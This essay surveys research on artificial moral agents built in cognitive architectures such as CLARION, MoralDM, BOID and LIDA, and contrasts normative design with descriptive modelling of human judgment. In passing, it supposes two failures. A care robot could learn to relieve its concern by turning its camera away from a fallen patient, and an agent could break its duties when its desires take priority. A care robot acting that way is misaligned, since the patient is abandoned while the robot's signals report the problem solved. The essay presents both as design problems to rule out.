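# Building artificial moral agents in cognitive architectures

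## Cognitive architectures, norms and artificial moral agents

A cognitive architecture is a fixed general design for memory, perception, decision and learning, on which researchers can build agents for many tasks. Soar, ACT-R and LIDA are well-known examples. *Toward ethical cognitive architectures for the development of artificial moral agents* (Cervantes, López and Cervantes, 2020) cites a survey that puts the total at several hundred over forty years. Psychologists use these architectures to model how people think. Computer scientists use them to build software agents and robots, and a few have tried to build agents that act morally. Hajdas (2025), in *How suited are cognitive architectures for implementing moral reasoning?*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, searched five databases and identified only nine implementations of moral reasoning. Six aimed at good conduct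 and three at reproducing human moral judgment.

### The decision cycle

Architectures differ considerably in detail, but most run some version of the same loop, usually several times a second. Suppose a hospital robot is bringing clean linen to a ward and comes across a man sitting on the corridor floor.

1. Perceive. Sensors deliver raw data, and perceptual modules turn the data into descriptions that the rest of the system can use: a person, on the floor, two metres ahead.
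2. Update working memory. Working memory is the store holding what the agent currently represents about its situation and goals. The description of the man joins a goal that is already there, linen to the ward by noon.
3. Retrieve knowledge. The contents of working memory serve as cues to long-term memory, which may return a fact (people on hospital floors are often ill) or a record of an earlier episode.
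4. Propose actions. The architecture matches working memory against procedural memory, the store of rules or schemes that pair situations with actions. Every rule whose conditions hold puts forward a candidate: drive round the man, stop and ask if he needs help, call a nurse.
5. Select one. Action selection is the process by which the architecture settles on one of the candidates. Some architectures compare numerical scores, others apply stored preferences of the form "A is better than B" or "reject C".
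6. Act. The robot carries out the action, the world changes, and the loop starts again. Many architectures also learn here, for instance by raising or lowering the score of the rule they have just used.

A programmer could write a linen robot without a cognitive architecture. In a program written for one task, the code that detects an obstacle often also determines how the robot responds, so a new job, such as guiding visitors, requires new code throughout. In an architecture, the programmer keeps the loop and the memories and changes what the memories contain. The difference is a matter of degree, since a well-organized program also keeps its data separate from its control flow. But an architecture's designers commit in advance to one set of mechanisms for everything the agent will do, including making moral decisions.

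### What makes an agent a moral one

An artificial moral agent is an artificial system designed to take moral considerations into account when it chooses actions. The term does not imply that the system is conscious or blameworthy. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) deliberately set aside the question of genuine moral agency. For them, the engineering problem is to get machines to act as if they were moral agents, which requires more than ordinary product safety. A robot that does harm in ignorance is perhaps no more to blame than a toaster that catches fire, but this does little to protect the people it might hurt. To minimise harm, the robot has to represent the harmful consequences of its options and take them into account when choosing.

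Allen and colleagues argue that designers may be unable to foresee the bad cases and engineer them away, because hundreds of engineers, often at different companies, contribute parts to a complex machine, and possibly none of them can grasp how the whole will respond to new inputs. Not everyone accepts that this calls for moral machines. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) challenges the usual justifications, including the prevention of harm, public trust, and the hope that machines will reason about morality better than people do.

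The philosopher James Moor gave the field its standard classification in 2006 and restated it in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) and *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). It has four kinds of agent:

- An ethical-impact agent is one whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner to keep appointments.
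- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, typically for safety or security. A cash machine that checks the balance and pays out the right amount is an example.
- An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor imagines a robot that distributes aid after a hurricane and has to decide whom to help first.
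- A full ethical agent makes such judgments too, and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. A normal adult human is the standard case.

Moor recommends aiming for explicit agents, because machines may never become full agents and he thinks stopping at implicit ones would be settling for too little. Most work on moral agents in cognitive architectures has followed him, at least in its ambitions.

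The border between implicit and explicit agents is less clear than the list suggests. In the earlier essay, Moor concedes that the difference may sometimes be only a matter of degree, and that an explicit agent need only act as if it had general principles. An agent with five hand-written moral rules for one simulated room looks explicit, because anyone can read the rules in its memory, but they cover hardly more situations than the cash machine's checks do. Whether it counts as explicit depends on whether one stresses the processing of ethical information or the variety of situations in Moor's definition.

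*Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents* (2021) recounts that the philosopher Anthony Beavers rejects the whole scheme as anthropocentric. He would call any agent that does the right thing a moral agent, however it came to do so, and keep "responsible moral agent" as a separate category. By this definition, the cash machine is already a moral agent when it does the right thing, and the interesting question becomes how reliably a design produces right action.

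### Norms, and three theories about them

Someone has to supply an artificial moral agent with a standard of right action. In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, Malle and Scheutz take moral norms as that standard, so in their view an agent without a system of norms cannot be morally competent. A norm is a statement that some action or state is obligatory, forbidden or permitted, often only in a given context.

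Logicians usually take obligation as basic and define the other two from it. If O*p* means that *p* is obligatory, then

- *p* is forbidden when O¬*p* holds (it is obligatory that not-*p*);
- *p* is permitted when ¬O¬*p* holds (it is not obligatory that not-*p*).

Under this definition, anything that no norm forbids is permitted, so a robot with a short list of prohibitions is free to do any harmful thing its designers forgot to list. Designers can instead write permissions separately, often as exceptions. For example, the linen robot may not enter a patient's room except when an alarm sounds inside. Norms that an agent can use are nearly always conditional, so the agent has to recognise from context that the condition holds before it can apply the norm.

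Norms also conflict, as when the robot ought to deliver the linen by noon but also ought to stay with the man on the floor until a nurse comes. Allen and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, which the agent must never violate, from soft ones, which it may stretch to pursue other goals. They note that ethicists make the same distinction between absolute and prima facie duties. In the decision cycle, a hard constraint can work as a filter that removes a candidate before selection, whatever its score. A soft constraint is more like a penalty on the score, which a large enough benefit can outweigh.

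Three traditions in moral philosophy give different accounts of where the norms come from, or of whether norms are the right starting point.

According to utilitarianism, the right action is the one that produces the greatest total happiness for everyone it affects. An agent that applies the theory has to predict the outcomes of its options and assign a value to each outcome.

According to deontological ethics, whether an action is right or wrong depends on whether it conforms to moral duties, such as the duty not to lie. Good results alone do not excuse a breach. An artificial agent that follows this theory needs a store of duties and a way to tell which ones apply.

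According to virtue ethics, good action comes from settled character traits, such as honesty or kindness, and the right thing to do is what a person with those traits would do. Virtue ethics is the hardest of the three theories to turn into a procedure, because it describes a kind of agent more than a way to calculate the right action.

*Machine Ethics* (2023) observes that designers have drawn mostly on the first two. But even a well-chosen theory leaves most of the problem unsolved for a psychologist or an engineer. As late as 2019, *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* found no solid cognitive or computational model of how people represent, activate and learn norms. These processes correspond fairly closely to what a cognitive architecture already has to do with knowledge, which is to store it, retrieve it when it becomes relevant, and revise it.

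### Top-down and bottom-up design

Even after designers decide what the agent ought to do, they have to implement it. Allen, Wallach and Smit describe two broad strategies for this, and most later writers have kept their terms.

In a top-down design, the programmer encodes explicit rules or a whole ethical theory, and the agent uses them to rank its options. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* gives two motives for this kind of control: people can predict what the machine will do, and they can scrutinise how it decided. But designers must choose which rules to encode, such as the Ten Commandments or Asimov's laws of robotics, and the rules can conflict. Allen and colleagues add that the principles philosophers propose often recommend incompatible actions, or none. Some of these principles also seem impossible to compute, because an action's consequences continue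 more or less without limit.

Moor has a reasonable answer to the worry about computation. People have no algorithm for ethics either, yet they sometimes act well, and computers often find acceptable solutions to problems whose best solution they cannot compute. The limit therefore applies to perfect utilitarian calculation. A robot that looks only a few steps ahead avoids it, but misses any later consequences.

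In a bottom-up design, moral behaviour arises from learned or built-in responses, without a top-down theory that ranks the options. Allen and colleagues mention genetic algorithms, learning algorithms and associative learning. They think the most practicable route might be a developmental one, similar to how children acquire a moral sense, but they note that this process is not very reliable in children.

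*Machine Ethics* links top-down design with deontology and bottom-up design with utilitarianism. The link seems loose at best, because where an agent's moral content comes from doesn't determine what kind of content it is. A programmer can build a top-down utilitarian by writing a formula for total happiness into an agent, and an agent can learn a prohibition from examples.

*Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen's later book, also includes hybrids of the two pure strategies. Cognitive architectures suit hybrids fairly well, because a programmer can write some rules into procedural memory by hand and the architecture's learning mechanisms can add others or adjust the rules' scores.

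### The case for using cognitive architectures

A programmer can attach a list of prohibitions to almost any controller, so none of this requires a cognitive architecture. The published reasons for preferring an architecture are mostly predictions about what it makes possible, and only working systems can confirm them.

The roboticist Matthias Scheutz argues in *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents* (2017) that robots in human settings will have to meet people's normative expectations or risk causing harm. He adds that no cognitive architecture at the time had even rudimentary moral competence, meaning the ability to judge situations by norms and values and to make sound decisions. Hajdas counts the use of cognitive architectures among the paper's key suggestions. But the need for moral competence does not alone settle where in a robot to build it, since a separate module that vetoed the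 commands of an otherwise ordinary controller might meet some of the same expectations.

Proponents' main argument for cognitive architectures is that people can inspect their reasoning. *Cognitive architectures for artificial intelligence ethics* (Bickley and Torgler, 2023) notes that separate subsystems handle goals and values, planning, deliberation and action, which should help people locate a fault and assign responsibility for it. If the linen robot drove straight past the man on the floor, a record of the cycle could show that it misclassified him as a laundry bag, that it recognised a person but retrieved no norm about helping, or that it retrieved the norm but gave more weight to the noon deadline. Each fault calls for a different repair, and engineers would have to guess which one had occurred if the system mapped camera images directly to wheel movements.

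This is an advantage if it holds in practice, but there are two reasons for doubt. A trace shows how the agent used its norms, but not whether the norms were good. Robots also often use neural networks for perception, which makes the first step of their processing opaque. Hajdas repeats the claim that architectures are easier to trace than machine-learned systems, but he excluded every study that used a neural network, so his nine cases cannot show whether the claim holds for systems that combine the two.

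Another argument for using cognitive architectures is that designers can reuse their general mechanisms. Bickley and Torgler quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who says moral reasoning depends on recognising causes and effects, imagining possible futures, and having a sense of what others believe and want. Ideally, an architecture already supports much of this. Hajdas, following Pat Langley and colleagues, lists belief maintenance, predictive simulation, planning and the execution of decisions as functions of such an architecture, so a designer should not have to build them again for ethics.

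It is uncertain how much work this saves. Cervantes and colleagues think that an ethical architecture also needs empathy, a system of motivation and moral emotions (such as anticipated guilt, which would count against an option before the agent takes it), and they treat all of these as unsolved technical challenges. They give two other reasons for building one. A complete model of human cognition has to include ethical decision-making, and agents that can process ethical information would have new uses, for instance in simulations of corruption or of how people behave in a pandemic. Neither reason implies that these agents would behave better than agents designed another way. Hajdas found no reuse between research groups, as no architecture appears twice among his nine studies.

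The remaining argument is about explanations that people can follow. Bickley and Torgler adopt Langley's requirement that an agent, when asked about its activities, should be able to retrieve how its choices relate to norms and explain this in accessible terms. An architecture that represents goals, norms and rejected options separately has the information needed for such an answer. The linen robot could report that it stopped because a person seemed to need help, which took priority over the delivery. Hajdas, citing Scheutz, adds that a system whose processing resembles human thought can offer justifications that humans understand. Cervantes and colleagues are more cautious. They list trust in moral agents as an unmet challenge, and name explainable artificial intelligence and formal proofs about the agent's moral reasoning as possible ways to build that trust.

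Explanations also matter for evaluation. Moor thinks that a robot's justifications are better evidence of its competence than a comparison of its decisions with human ones, because people disagree about ethics. If the justifications are at least as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers, he would conclude by induction that the robot is competent in that area. However, a programmer can attach a well-written justification to any action, and people may find it persuasive even if the reason it gives played no part in the choice. For Moor's test to work, the explanation has to come from the same record of norms and options that produced the action. A cognitive architecture makes this possible, but its builders still have to connect the explanation to that record.

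## Acting well and reproducing human judgment as different goals

Psychologists who model moral judgment test their programs mainly by comparing the programs' decisions with human ones, but Moor does not want to judge moral machines this way. The psychologists use the same kinds of architecture as designers of moral agents, and the resulting programs can look alike because both take in a description of a situation and return a verdict or an action. Since the two groups have different goals, Hajdas sorts his nine implementations by aim before comparing them in any other way.

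The normative design goal is for an agent to act as it ought to by some stated standard, whether or not people would act that way. A descriptive model is meant to reproduce how people judge or act, and researchers test it against human data. Awad, Levine and colleagues make the corresponding distinction within ethics in *Computational ethics*. Descriptive ethics is the study of existing moral beliefs and behaviour, usually in people, and normative ethics is the attempt to determine what is right and wrong.

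| Question | Normative design goal | Descriptive model |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the standard come from? | An ethical theory, a law, a professional code or a list of norms that the designers chose | Records of how people judged or behaved |
| What counts as an error? | Breaking the standard, even where most people would break it too | Departing from the human data, even where the model's answer is morally better |
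| What evidence decides success? | Conduct that meets the standard, including in situations the designers did not prepare for | A close fit to human ratings, choices or response times, preferably on cases the modellers had not seen |
| What happens to human biases? | Designers try to keep them out | The model should show them |

A system can succeed at reproducing human judgment without acting well. One of Hajdas's nine cases is eBICA, an architecture for modelling emotion, whose simulated agents can hit, yield to, greet or ignore one another. Its builders saw the agents' ability to maintain a social hierarchy much as people do as a point in the model's favour, but that similarity would not justify a care robot hitting a patient.

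### When most people approve of a forbidden act

Suppose a confused patient keeps asking the hospital robot when her husband, who died years ago, will visit. Researchers ask a hundred people whether the robot may tell her that he is coming tomorrow, and sixty say yes. A hospital norm forbids staff and machines to deceive patients.

A descriptive model should reproduce the respondents' 60% approval of the lie. If it simulated a population in which only 20% approved, it would be a poor model, even if disapproving of the lie is admirable. An agent built to follow the hospital's norm should never tell the lie. It will disagree with most of the respondents, but that isn't evidence of a fault. If programmers let the descriptive model control the robot and act on its percentages, the robot would deceive patients in about six of every ten such conversations.

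The hospital could instead adopt majority opinion as its standard. Human data would then determine what the agent ought to do, but the two goals would still differ, because the agent should now tell the lie every time, while the descriptive model should still return 60%. The goals also differ if the norm against deception is a soft constraint. Another duty might sometimes outweigh it, but the number of people who approve would not by itself be such a duty.

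Even for a descriptive model, success depends on the measure. A program that always approves of the lie agrees with 60 of the 100 respondents. A program that approves at random 60% of the time agrees with only 52 on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52), but only the random program reproduces the 60/40 split. Modellers therefore have to say whether they want to predict the usual answer or the spread of answers.

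Biases raise a further difficulty, as two well-known dilemmas illustrate. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge problem, the only way to save the five is to push a person off a bridge into the trolley's path. Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2016) report in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* that most people who see the problems separately favour action in the first and disapprove of it in the second, and that considering both at once makes their judgments more consistent. A good model of human judgment would have to show this effect of presentation, but it would be a defect in an agent meant to act well if its answer changed because it had just considered another case.

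It is less clear whether the difference between the two verdicts is itself a bias. A utilitarian would probably say it is, since both actions trade one life for five. Many deontologists would call it a correct response to a real moral difference, because the person on the bridge is used as a means. A psychologist can measure the difference without taking sides, but calling it a mistake requires a normative standard.

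### Two models of trolley judgments in CLARION

Bretz and Sun's *Two Models of Moral Judgment* (2018) is an example of descriptive work in CLARION, a cognitive architecture that Sun developed. CLARION distinguishes implicit processes, which people find hard to put into words, from explicit ones, and represents an agent's motives. According to Hajdas, the simulated agents rated how permissible an action was in variants of the trolley problem, such as pushing a person onto the tracks by hand or dropping them there by pressing a button. Bretz and Sun then compared the ratings, and how quickly each model selected an answer, with data from human participants.

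The first model implements the theory that moral judgment is a conflict between emotion and reason. Emotion quickly produces a deontological judgment (do not push him), while a slower calculation adds up the lives. Bretz and Sun modeled this conflict with CLARION's subsystems for action and for reasoning. Their second model has no such strict division. Implicit and explicit processes interact, and the individual's motives influence the outcome.

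The first model reproduced part of the human pattern but failed to match the data on impersonal dilemmas, in which the agent does harm at a distance, for instance with a switch. The second captured all the major aspects of the data. Hajdas gives no numerical measure of the fit and does not explain why the first model failed. A plausible guess is that a conflict theory predicts little conflict in impersonal cases. If distant harm provokes only a weak emotional response, the calculation should almost always determine the judgment, and the model would approve of saving the larger number more uniformly than people do.

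Bretz and Sun concluded that motivation may be a better basis for explaining moral judgment than a simple conflict of emotion and reason. This conclusion is about how people judge, and is not a reason to take moral advice from the second model. If the participants judged a dilemma wrongly, the second model reproduced their mistake more faithfully than the first.

### MoralDM

The MoralDM program decides moral dilemmas and explains human choices by a switch between two modes of reasoning. Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008), in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*, built it from several reasoning components, without the perception and repeated decision cycle of a full architecture. They aimed to describe human moral judgment because, as Dehghani (2009) explains in *A Cognitive Model of Recognition-Based Moral Decision Making*, models that weigh costs against benefits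 fail to predict how people behave when morality is involved.

One of Dehghani and colleagues' test cases concerns a convoy of food trucks on its way to a refugee camp during a famine. Sending it to a second camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Even so, people tend to leave the convoy on its course. Dehghani and colleagues attribute this to sacred values, which a community refuses to trade against other goods. When a sacred value such as human life is at stake, people pay less attention to quantities and prefer inaction to an action that violates the value.

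MoralDM starts from a simplified English version of the dilemma, which a language system translates into logical formulas with some human help. A fixed set of rules then checks for sacred values, using a knowledge base of about 1.2 million facts. If it finds none, MoralDM chooses the option with the highest total utility. If it finds one, the program first asks whether the outcomes *A* and *B* differ enough to matter. The answer depends on a parameter *k*:

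- *A* and *B* are close when |*A* − *B*| ≤ *k* · max(|*A*|, |*B*|);
- *A* and *B* are distant when |*A* − *B*| > *k* · max(|*A*|, |*B*|).

A larger *k* makes the program ignore larger differences. For comparable outcomes, MoralDM initially sets *k* = 1 − |*a*|/|*b*|, where *a* is the smaller quantity. It then adds a correction ε if the case involves a sacred value and subtracts ε if it does not. The correction is *k*/(1 − *k*) for *k* below ½ and (1 − *k*)/*k* otherwise.

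The death tolls in the convoy case, 100 and 1,000, show the effect. They give *k* = 0.9, which puts the difference of 900 exactly on the boundary, and ε is about 0.11. With a sacred value, *k* rises to about 1.01, the threshold becomes 1,011 and the two tolls count as close. Without one, *k* falls to about 0.79, the threshold becomes 789 and they count as distant. (Dehghani and colleagues instead assign a utility of 900 to diverting the convoy and −900 to inaction, and call these close. Under their printed definition, two numbers of opposite sign are always distant for any *k* up to 1.)

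Because MoralDM computes *k* from the outcomes, any two comparable outcomes with the same sign start on the boundary, and the correction moves them to one side or the other. The mechanism is therefore closer to a switch than to a dial, although the program also adjusts *k* for causal structure, such as whether the harm is direct or indirect. When a sacred value is present, MoralDM picks the option that does not violate it if the outcomes are close, so the convoy stays on its course, and the option with the higher utility if they are distant.

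A second component reasons by analogy. It compares the structure of the new dilemma with every dilemma MoralDM has already solved, and chooses the most common decision among those that are similar enough. If the rules and the analogies disagree, MoralDM follows the rules. If only one of them produces an answer, MoralDM uses that answer.

In the first experiment, MoralDM matched the human subjects' choice in all eight dilemmas, which came from two psychological studies. Random choice would do this about once in 256 attempts. But people had preferred the option with the lower total utility in all eight, so a program that always chose that option would have matched them too. In the second experiment, MoralDM matched the human choice in eleven of twelve dilemmas, eight of which the researchers had to encode by hand because the language system could not translate them. With its rules alone, it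 matched eight of the twelve, so analogy clearly helped. However, MoralDM gives one answer per dilemma, so it could match the choice reported for the subjects as a group but could not reproduce a 60–40 split among them.

One failure of MoralDM's rules shows how the two goals would lead to different repairs. In a dilemma about Israeli settlements, MoralDM had no rule for determining that Israeli land is a sacred value for Israelis. A programmer could improve a descriptive model of Israeli subjects by adding that value, but adding it to an agent that should act well would require the designers to take a side in a political conflict.

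Blass and Forbus, in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, object that comparing a new case with every known case is computationally intractable and implausible as an account of human thought. Only the first objection would matter to an engineer who just wanted good decisions.

### Another meaning of "normative"

Researchers who study multi-agent systems use "normative" differently. They call an agent normative if it represents norms and can take them into account, whether or not it obeys them. The BOID architecture, named after beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, is a standard example. It stores obligations separately from desires so that the two can conflict, and the designer decides which has priority. If desires come first, the agent represents its duties but breaks them whenever they conflict with its desires. It still counts as normative in this sense, but it is a failure if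 its designers wanted it to do its duty.

An agent can also be normative in one sense but not the other. Moor's cash machine acts as it should without representing any norm. A tax authority might simulate thousands of taxpayers, each with an explicit duty to declare its income, to predict how many real taxpayers will cheat. Those agents are normative in the multi-agent sense, but the model is descriptive, so its creators would want some of them to cheat.

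### What human judgments can and cannot settle

The usual objection to letting an accurate descriptive model run a robot is that facts about what people do cannot settle what an agent ought to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* attributes this view to philosophers who hold that no moral "ought" follows from a psychological "is". In the hospital case, the survey result alone does not imply that the robot may lie to the patient. The inference needs another premise, such as that a robot may do whatever most people approve of. That premise is itself normative, and a second survey showing that most people accept it would face the same objection.

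Awad and colleagues describe a German commission, established in 2016, that prohibited autonomous vehicles from using people's ages to decide whom to save when they can save one person only at the expense of another. Research on public opinion, however, found that people were typically willing to spare the young over the old. A vehicle that acted on an accurate model of public opinion would therefore break the commission's rule. Someone has to choose between the two standards before anyone can say whether the vehicle has failed, and the disagreement does not show that the commission was right.

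In *On How to Build a Moral Machine*, Bello and Bringsjord (2013) argue that theories of machine ethics should be consistent with data on human moral cognition. To make moral judgments, a machine has to work out who is a person, who acted freely, and who counts as a moral agent or as someone whom others can wrong. Philosophers have no widely accepted account of any of these concepts, and Bello and Bringsjord don't expect them to agree on one. They also doubt that a machine could always do the right thing according to a general ethical theory and still explain itself in terms its human partners would understand. They tentatively propose studying the folk concepts behind people's moral intuitions, meaning the concepts people use without philosophical training, and how these depend on human cognitive architecture.

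They tried this on intuitions about the self and causal responsibility. They took an existing computational model of mindreading (the ability to work out what others believe and want) and added constraints from a psychological theory of how people think about near and distant things. They hypothesised that how mindreading interacts with the way people organise concepts would explain much of the variation in the reported intuitions. They describe the results as initial.

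This argument is compatible with the gap between "is" and "ought" if psychology supplies only the meanings of the words in a norm. For example, the norm "Do not deliberately deceive patients" requires an account of "deliberately". If designers invent their own, the robot may break the norm as everyone at the hospital understands it while still complying with the program's definition. Using the ordinary concept prevents this without requiring the robot to do what most people would do. Designers might be able to handle free choice in the same way. If people call a choice free when the person wanted to make it and nothing constrained them, a program can check for both conditions without solving the problem of free will.

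Ordinary concepts may already contain moral judgments. *Morality and Cognitive Science* reports that moral judgment may partly influence judgments about intention and free will, though one might expect only the reverse. If people more readily call a side effect intentional when they think it is bad, a robot that uses their concept of intention also adopts some of their moral opinions, including any mistaken ones. Bello and Bringsjord make a good case that designers need the descriptive work, but the data are not enough to decide which parts of a folk concept to keep.

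### Proposals to combine the two

One project can pursue both goals, as the LIDA project does, if the researchers test each separately. Other proposals go further and give descriptive and normative components different roles within a single system.

In *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, Olson (2022) proposes that an agent learn conventions from people but start with a few moral axioms that this learning cannot overturn. Conventions change and are partly arbitrary, so an agent can only learn them from others. If it also learns its basic moral beliefs that way, getting them right depends on luck, because it would have learned the opposite just as readily from bad data. Olson's example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that repeated abuse it had learned from Twitter users and went offline on the day of its release.

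Olson's proposed test adapts a questionnaire that psychologists use to find out whether children distinguish morality from convention. Researchers would first train the agent on correctly labelled actions and then on the same actions with the labels reversed. The agent should change its views on what to wear to a meeting but still judge that hitting people with a bat is wrong. Olson raises the best objection to his scheme, which is that the axioms also come from people, the designers, so the agent merely ranks one group's judgments above another's. He hopes that very abstract axioms will depend less on the outlook of a particular society, but he takes the objection seriously.

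Kennedy (2022), in *Metacognitive Agents for Ethical Decision Support*, would use a descriptive model to find out where human decisions go wrong. Her example is a manager who wants to treat employees well but, under pressure, overlooks those whose problems did not come up in a meeting. Psychologists call this availability bias. Her plan has five models:

- M0 follows the required decision process, for instance by considering the consequences for everyone affected, and has no biases.
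- M1 simulates the biased manager.
- M2 has the same biases as M1 but also has metacognition, the ability to monitor and correct its own reasoning. It compares what it is doing with M0 and makes adjustments.
- M3 uses that ability to advise a simulated agent of type M1.
- M4 advises a human being.

Building biases into an agent only to correct them would be a roundabout way to make a well-behaved robot, but it makes more sense for an adviser. M3 can explain that it was also inclined towards the first option, but changed its choice because it had ignored information that was out of sight. M1 succeeds if it errs as people do, whereas M2 succeeds if its decisions meet the requirements in M0, which do not have to be optimal. Kennedy thinks that a democratic, participatory process should set those requirements. Her paper is a research plan without results, so it remains open whether such metacognition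 would catch the biases in practice.

Awad and colleagues want the two kinds of work to correct each other. They adapt reflective equilibrium, a method in moral philosophy that compares general principles with judgments about particular cases and revises one or the other until they agree. In their computational version, the principles are expressed in logic, mathematics or code, and the judgments come from representative samples of experts and the public.

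They illustrate this with the allocation of donated kidneys. An algorithm might begin with the principle of maximising the number of transplants. If several allocations achieve the maximum, data on what the public considers important can break the tie. Suppose the algorithm then favours patients in better general health. Tests might show that this puts poorer patients at a disadvantage, because they are more likely to have other illnesses, and the designers would revise the algorithm and test it again. Awad and colleagues also discuss an approach that filters public opinion. Researchers ask people which features of a patient are morally relevant, such as urgency, and which are not, such as race. They then measure how much weight people give to the relevant features, and can later modify the weights in light of what unbiased participants would choose.

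This is a partial answer to the objection about "is" and "ought". The method treats people's judgments as evidence about what is right, which further evidence or argument can outweigh, so their approval alone does not establish that an act is right. Anyone who thinks that moral intuitions are not evidence will reject the method. Awad and colleagues also concede that the researchers likely to run the process come mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and that its practical steps have not been settled. The method also leaves open how to resolve a conflict. In the hospital case, it would identify a clash between the norm against deception and the judgments of the sixty people who approve of the lie, but the hospital would still have to decide whether to revise the norm or discount the survey.

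## LIDA and the CareBot simulation

LIDA is a cognitive architecture that is both a model of the human mind and a design for software agents and robots. Stan Franklin's research group at the University of Memphis developed it from IDA, a program that found new postings for US Navy sailors at the end of a tour of duty. Wallach, Franklin and Allen make the case for giving LIDA moral tasks in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* (2010), where they argue that an agent can make many moral decisions with the same mechanisms it uses for all its other decisions.

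Wallach and colleagues treat moral decisions like other choices of action, except that norms, values and principles largely determine which responses are acceptable, often when the agent's information is incomplete or false. A designer could therefore put the moral content into the architecture's ordinary memories, without building a separate moral faculty. They allow that some moral decisions may need extra mechanisms, which they leave aside. They also do not commit the agent to an ethical theory. It should consider as much ethically relevant information as it can in the time available, even if this makes it neither a perfect utilitarian nor a perfect deontologist.

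This thesis is easy to defend in one sense, because one can describe almost any decision in the terms of a sufficiently general architecture. That doesn't show that a LIDA agent would make good decisions, and Wallach and colleagues concede that nobody can assess such an agent's moral judgment without building and testing it. When they wrote, parts of LIDA were running and the rest had only been designed.

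### From a cry for help to an action

LIDA's cycle follows global workspace theory, an account of consciousness by the psychologist Bernard Baars. In this theory, many specialised processes run in parallel in the brain and compete for attention, and the winner's content then becomes available to all the others. LIDA's designers copy this function without claiming that their agents feel anything. Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011) argue in *Consciousness and Ethics* that the function has a role in most moral decisions.

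In *Constrained Incrementalist Moral Decision Making for a Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architecture* (2015), Madl and Franklin imagine a care robot whose patient falls and cries for help. LIDA's feature detectors, small programs that monitor the sensor data, respond first. One detects quick, uncontrolled downward movement, and another detects cries for help. Both pass activation (a number representing how relevant something currently is) to nodes in perceptual associative memory, a network whose nodes represent objects, categories, events, actions and feelings. Nodes whose activation exceeds a threshold enter the workspace, which is LIDA's working memory.

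The new material in the workspace cues long-term memory, which might return memories of the patient's earlier falls or her medication. Small special-purpose programs, called codelets in LIDA, then combine percepts and memories into a model of the current situation. In *LIDA*, Franklin, Madl and colleagues (2013) call everything up to this point the understanding phase.

The model may contain more than the agent can consider at once, so an attending phase follows. Each attention codelet searches the workspace for one kind of content, such as signs of danger, and bundles what it finds into a coalition. The coalitions compete in the global workspace, and LIDA broadcasts the one with the highest activation to all its modules.

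The broadcast goes mainly to procedural memory, which holds schemes. Each scheme records a context, an action, an expected result, and an estimate of how likely the action is to produce that result in that context. If the broadcast represents a fallen patient and includes a feeling of concern, it matches the scheme for calling the emergency services. LIDA then copies the scheme, fills in the details of the case, and passes the copy to action selection. Other schemes may match too, and copies from earlier cycles may still be available. Action selection picks one of the available copies, based partly on how well its context matches and how strong the relevant feelings are, and a final module turns it into movements.

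In LIDA's model of human cognition, a cycle takes about 300 milliseconds. Because cycles overlap, five to ten can occur every second. Franklin and colleagues tested these timings with agents that reproduced four laboratory experiments. The simplest agent pressed a button when a light turned green. Its cycles averaged 283 milliseconds over 30 runs, compared with 200 milliseconds inferred from the reaction times of adult humans. These experiments tested LIDA only as a descriptive model.

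The competition for the broadcast is critical for a moral agent. If a battery warning wins over the patient's fall, no new scheme for helping her becomes available in that cycle, however good the robot's rules about helping are. (LIDA's design also includes alarms, in which a learned danger pattern triggers an action without passing through the workspace or the broadcast.) Designers therefore have to decide what the agent should notice as well as what it should do. Wallach and colleagues expect it to need attention codelets that respond to the faces and voices of the people its actions affect.

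### Feelings as stored values

LIDA has no separate system of drives, because feelings supply all its motivation. Each feeling is a node in perceptual memory with a fixed valence, either always positive or always negative. Distress at a lack of oxygen is one node, and relief at the next breath is another. Kugele (2023), in *Embodied, Simulation-Based Cognition*, a dissertation from Franklin's group, defines a feeling's valence at a given moment as

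*v* = *s* · *a*,

where *s* is the feeling's sign (+1 or −1) and *a* is its current activation. If concern has a negative sign, an activation of 0.8 gives it a valence of −0.8, which shrinks to −0.1 when the activation drops to 0.1.

A strong feeling adds activation to the coalition that contains it, which helps the coalition win the broadcast. Once broadcast, the feeling also adds activation to every scheme that has it in its context. Bottom-up values influence the choice of action through these two effects. A designer connects the detectors for falls and cries to a concern node, sets the weights, and includes concern in the context of the scheme that calls for help, without having to write the rule "help people who fall". Learning can later link feelings to other objects, people and situations.

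Some of these links may be harmful. Wallach and colleagues mention prejudice, which can arise when negative feelings attach automatically to anyone outside the agent's own group. They call LIDA itself morally neutral because an agent may act on strongly reinforced impulses without considering what others need.

Kugele describes a later version that distinguishes liking something from wanting it. An agent learns to value an event that relieves a bad feeling, as drinking relieves thirst, and to avoid one that worsens it, as exercise worsens thirst. A care robot might learn this way to fetch a nurse, because its concern subsides when the nurse takes over. But its concern might also subside if it turned its camera away from the patient, and the learning rule alone does not distinguish the two kinds of relief. Designers would have to rule out the second kind by other means.

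In 2013 all of this was still a design. Franklin and colleagues list several parts of LIDA that they had not yet implemented, including feelings, internal actions, and the codelets that would appraise events emotionally.

### Proposers, objectors and a timer

Wallach and colleagues think that people make almost all their decisions, including moral ones, within a single cycle. Deliberation usually begins when a situation seems new and no learned response fits it. For these cases, LIDA adapts an idea from William James, who described voluntary decisions as a contest between proposals and objections. LIDA implements this with attention codelets. A proposer brings a possible action into the broadcast, an objector adds a reason against it, and a supporter adds a reason for it.

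Their example is an employee who has learned to use Photoshop, an expensive image editor, at work and is tempted to copy it onto a home computer.

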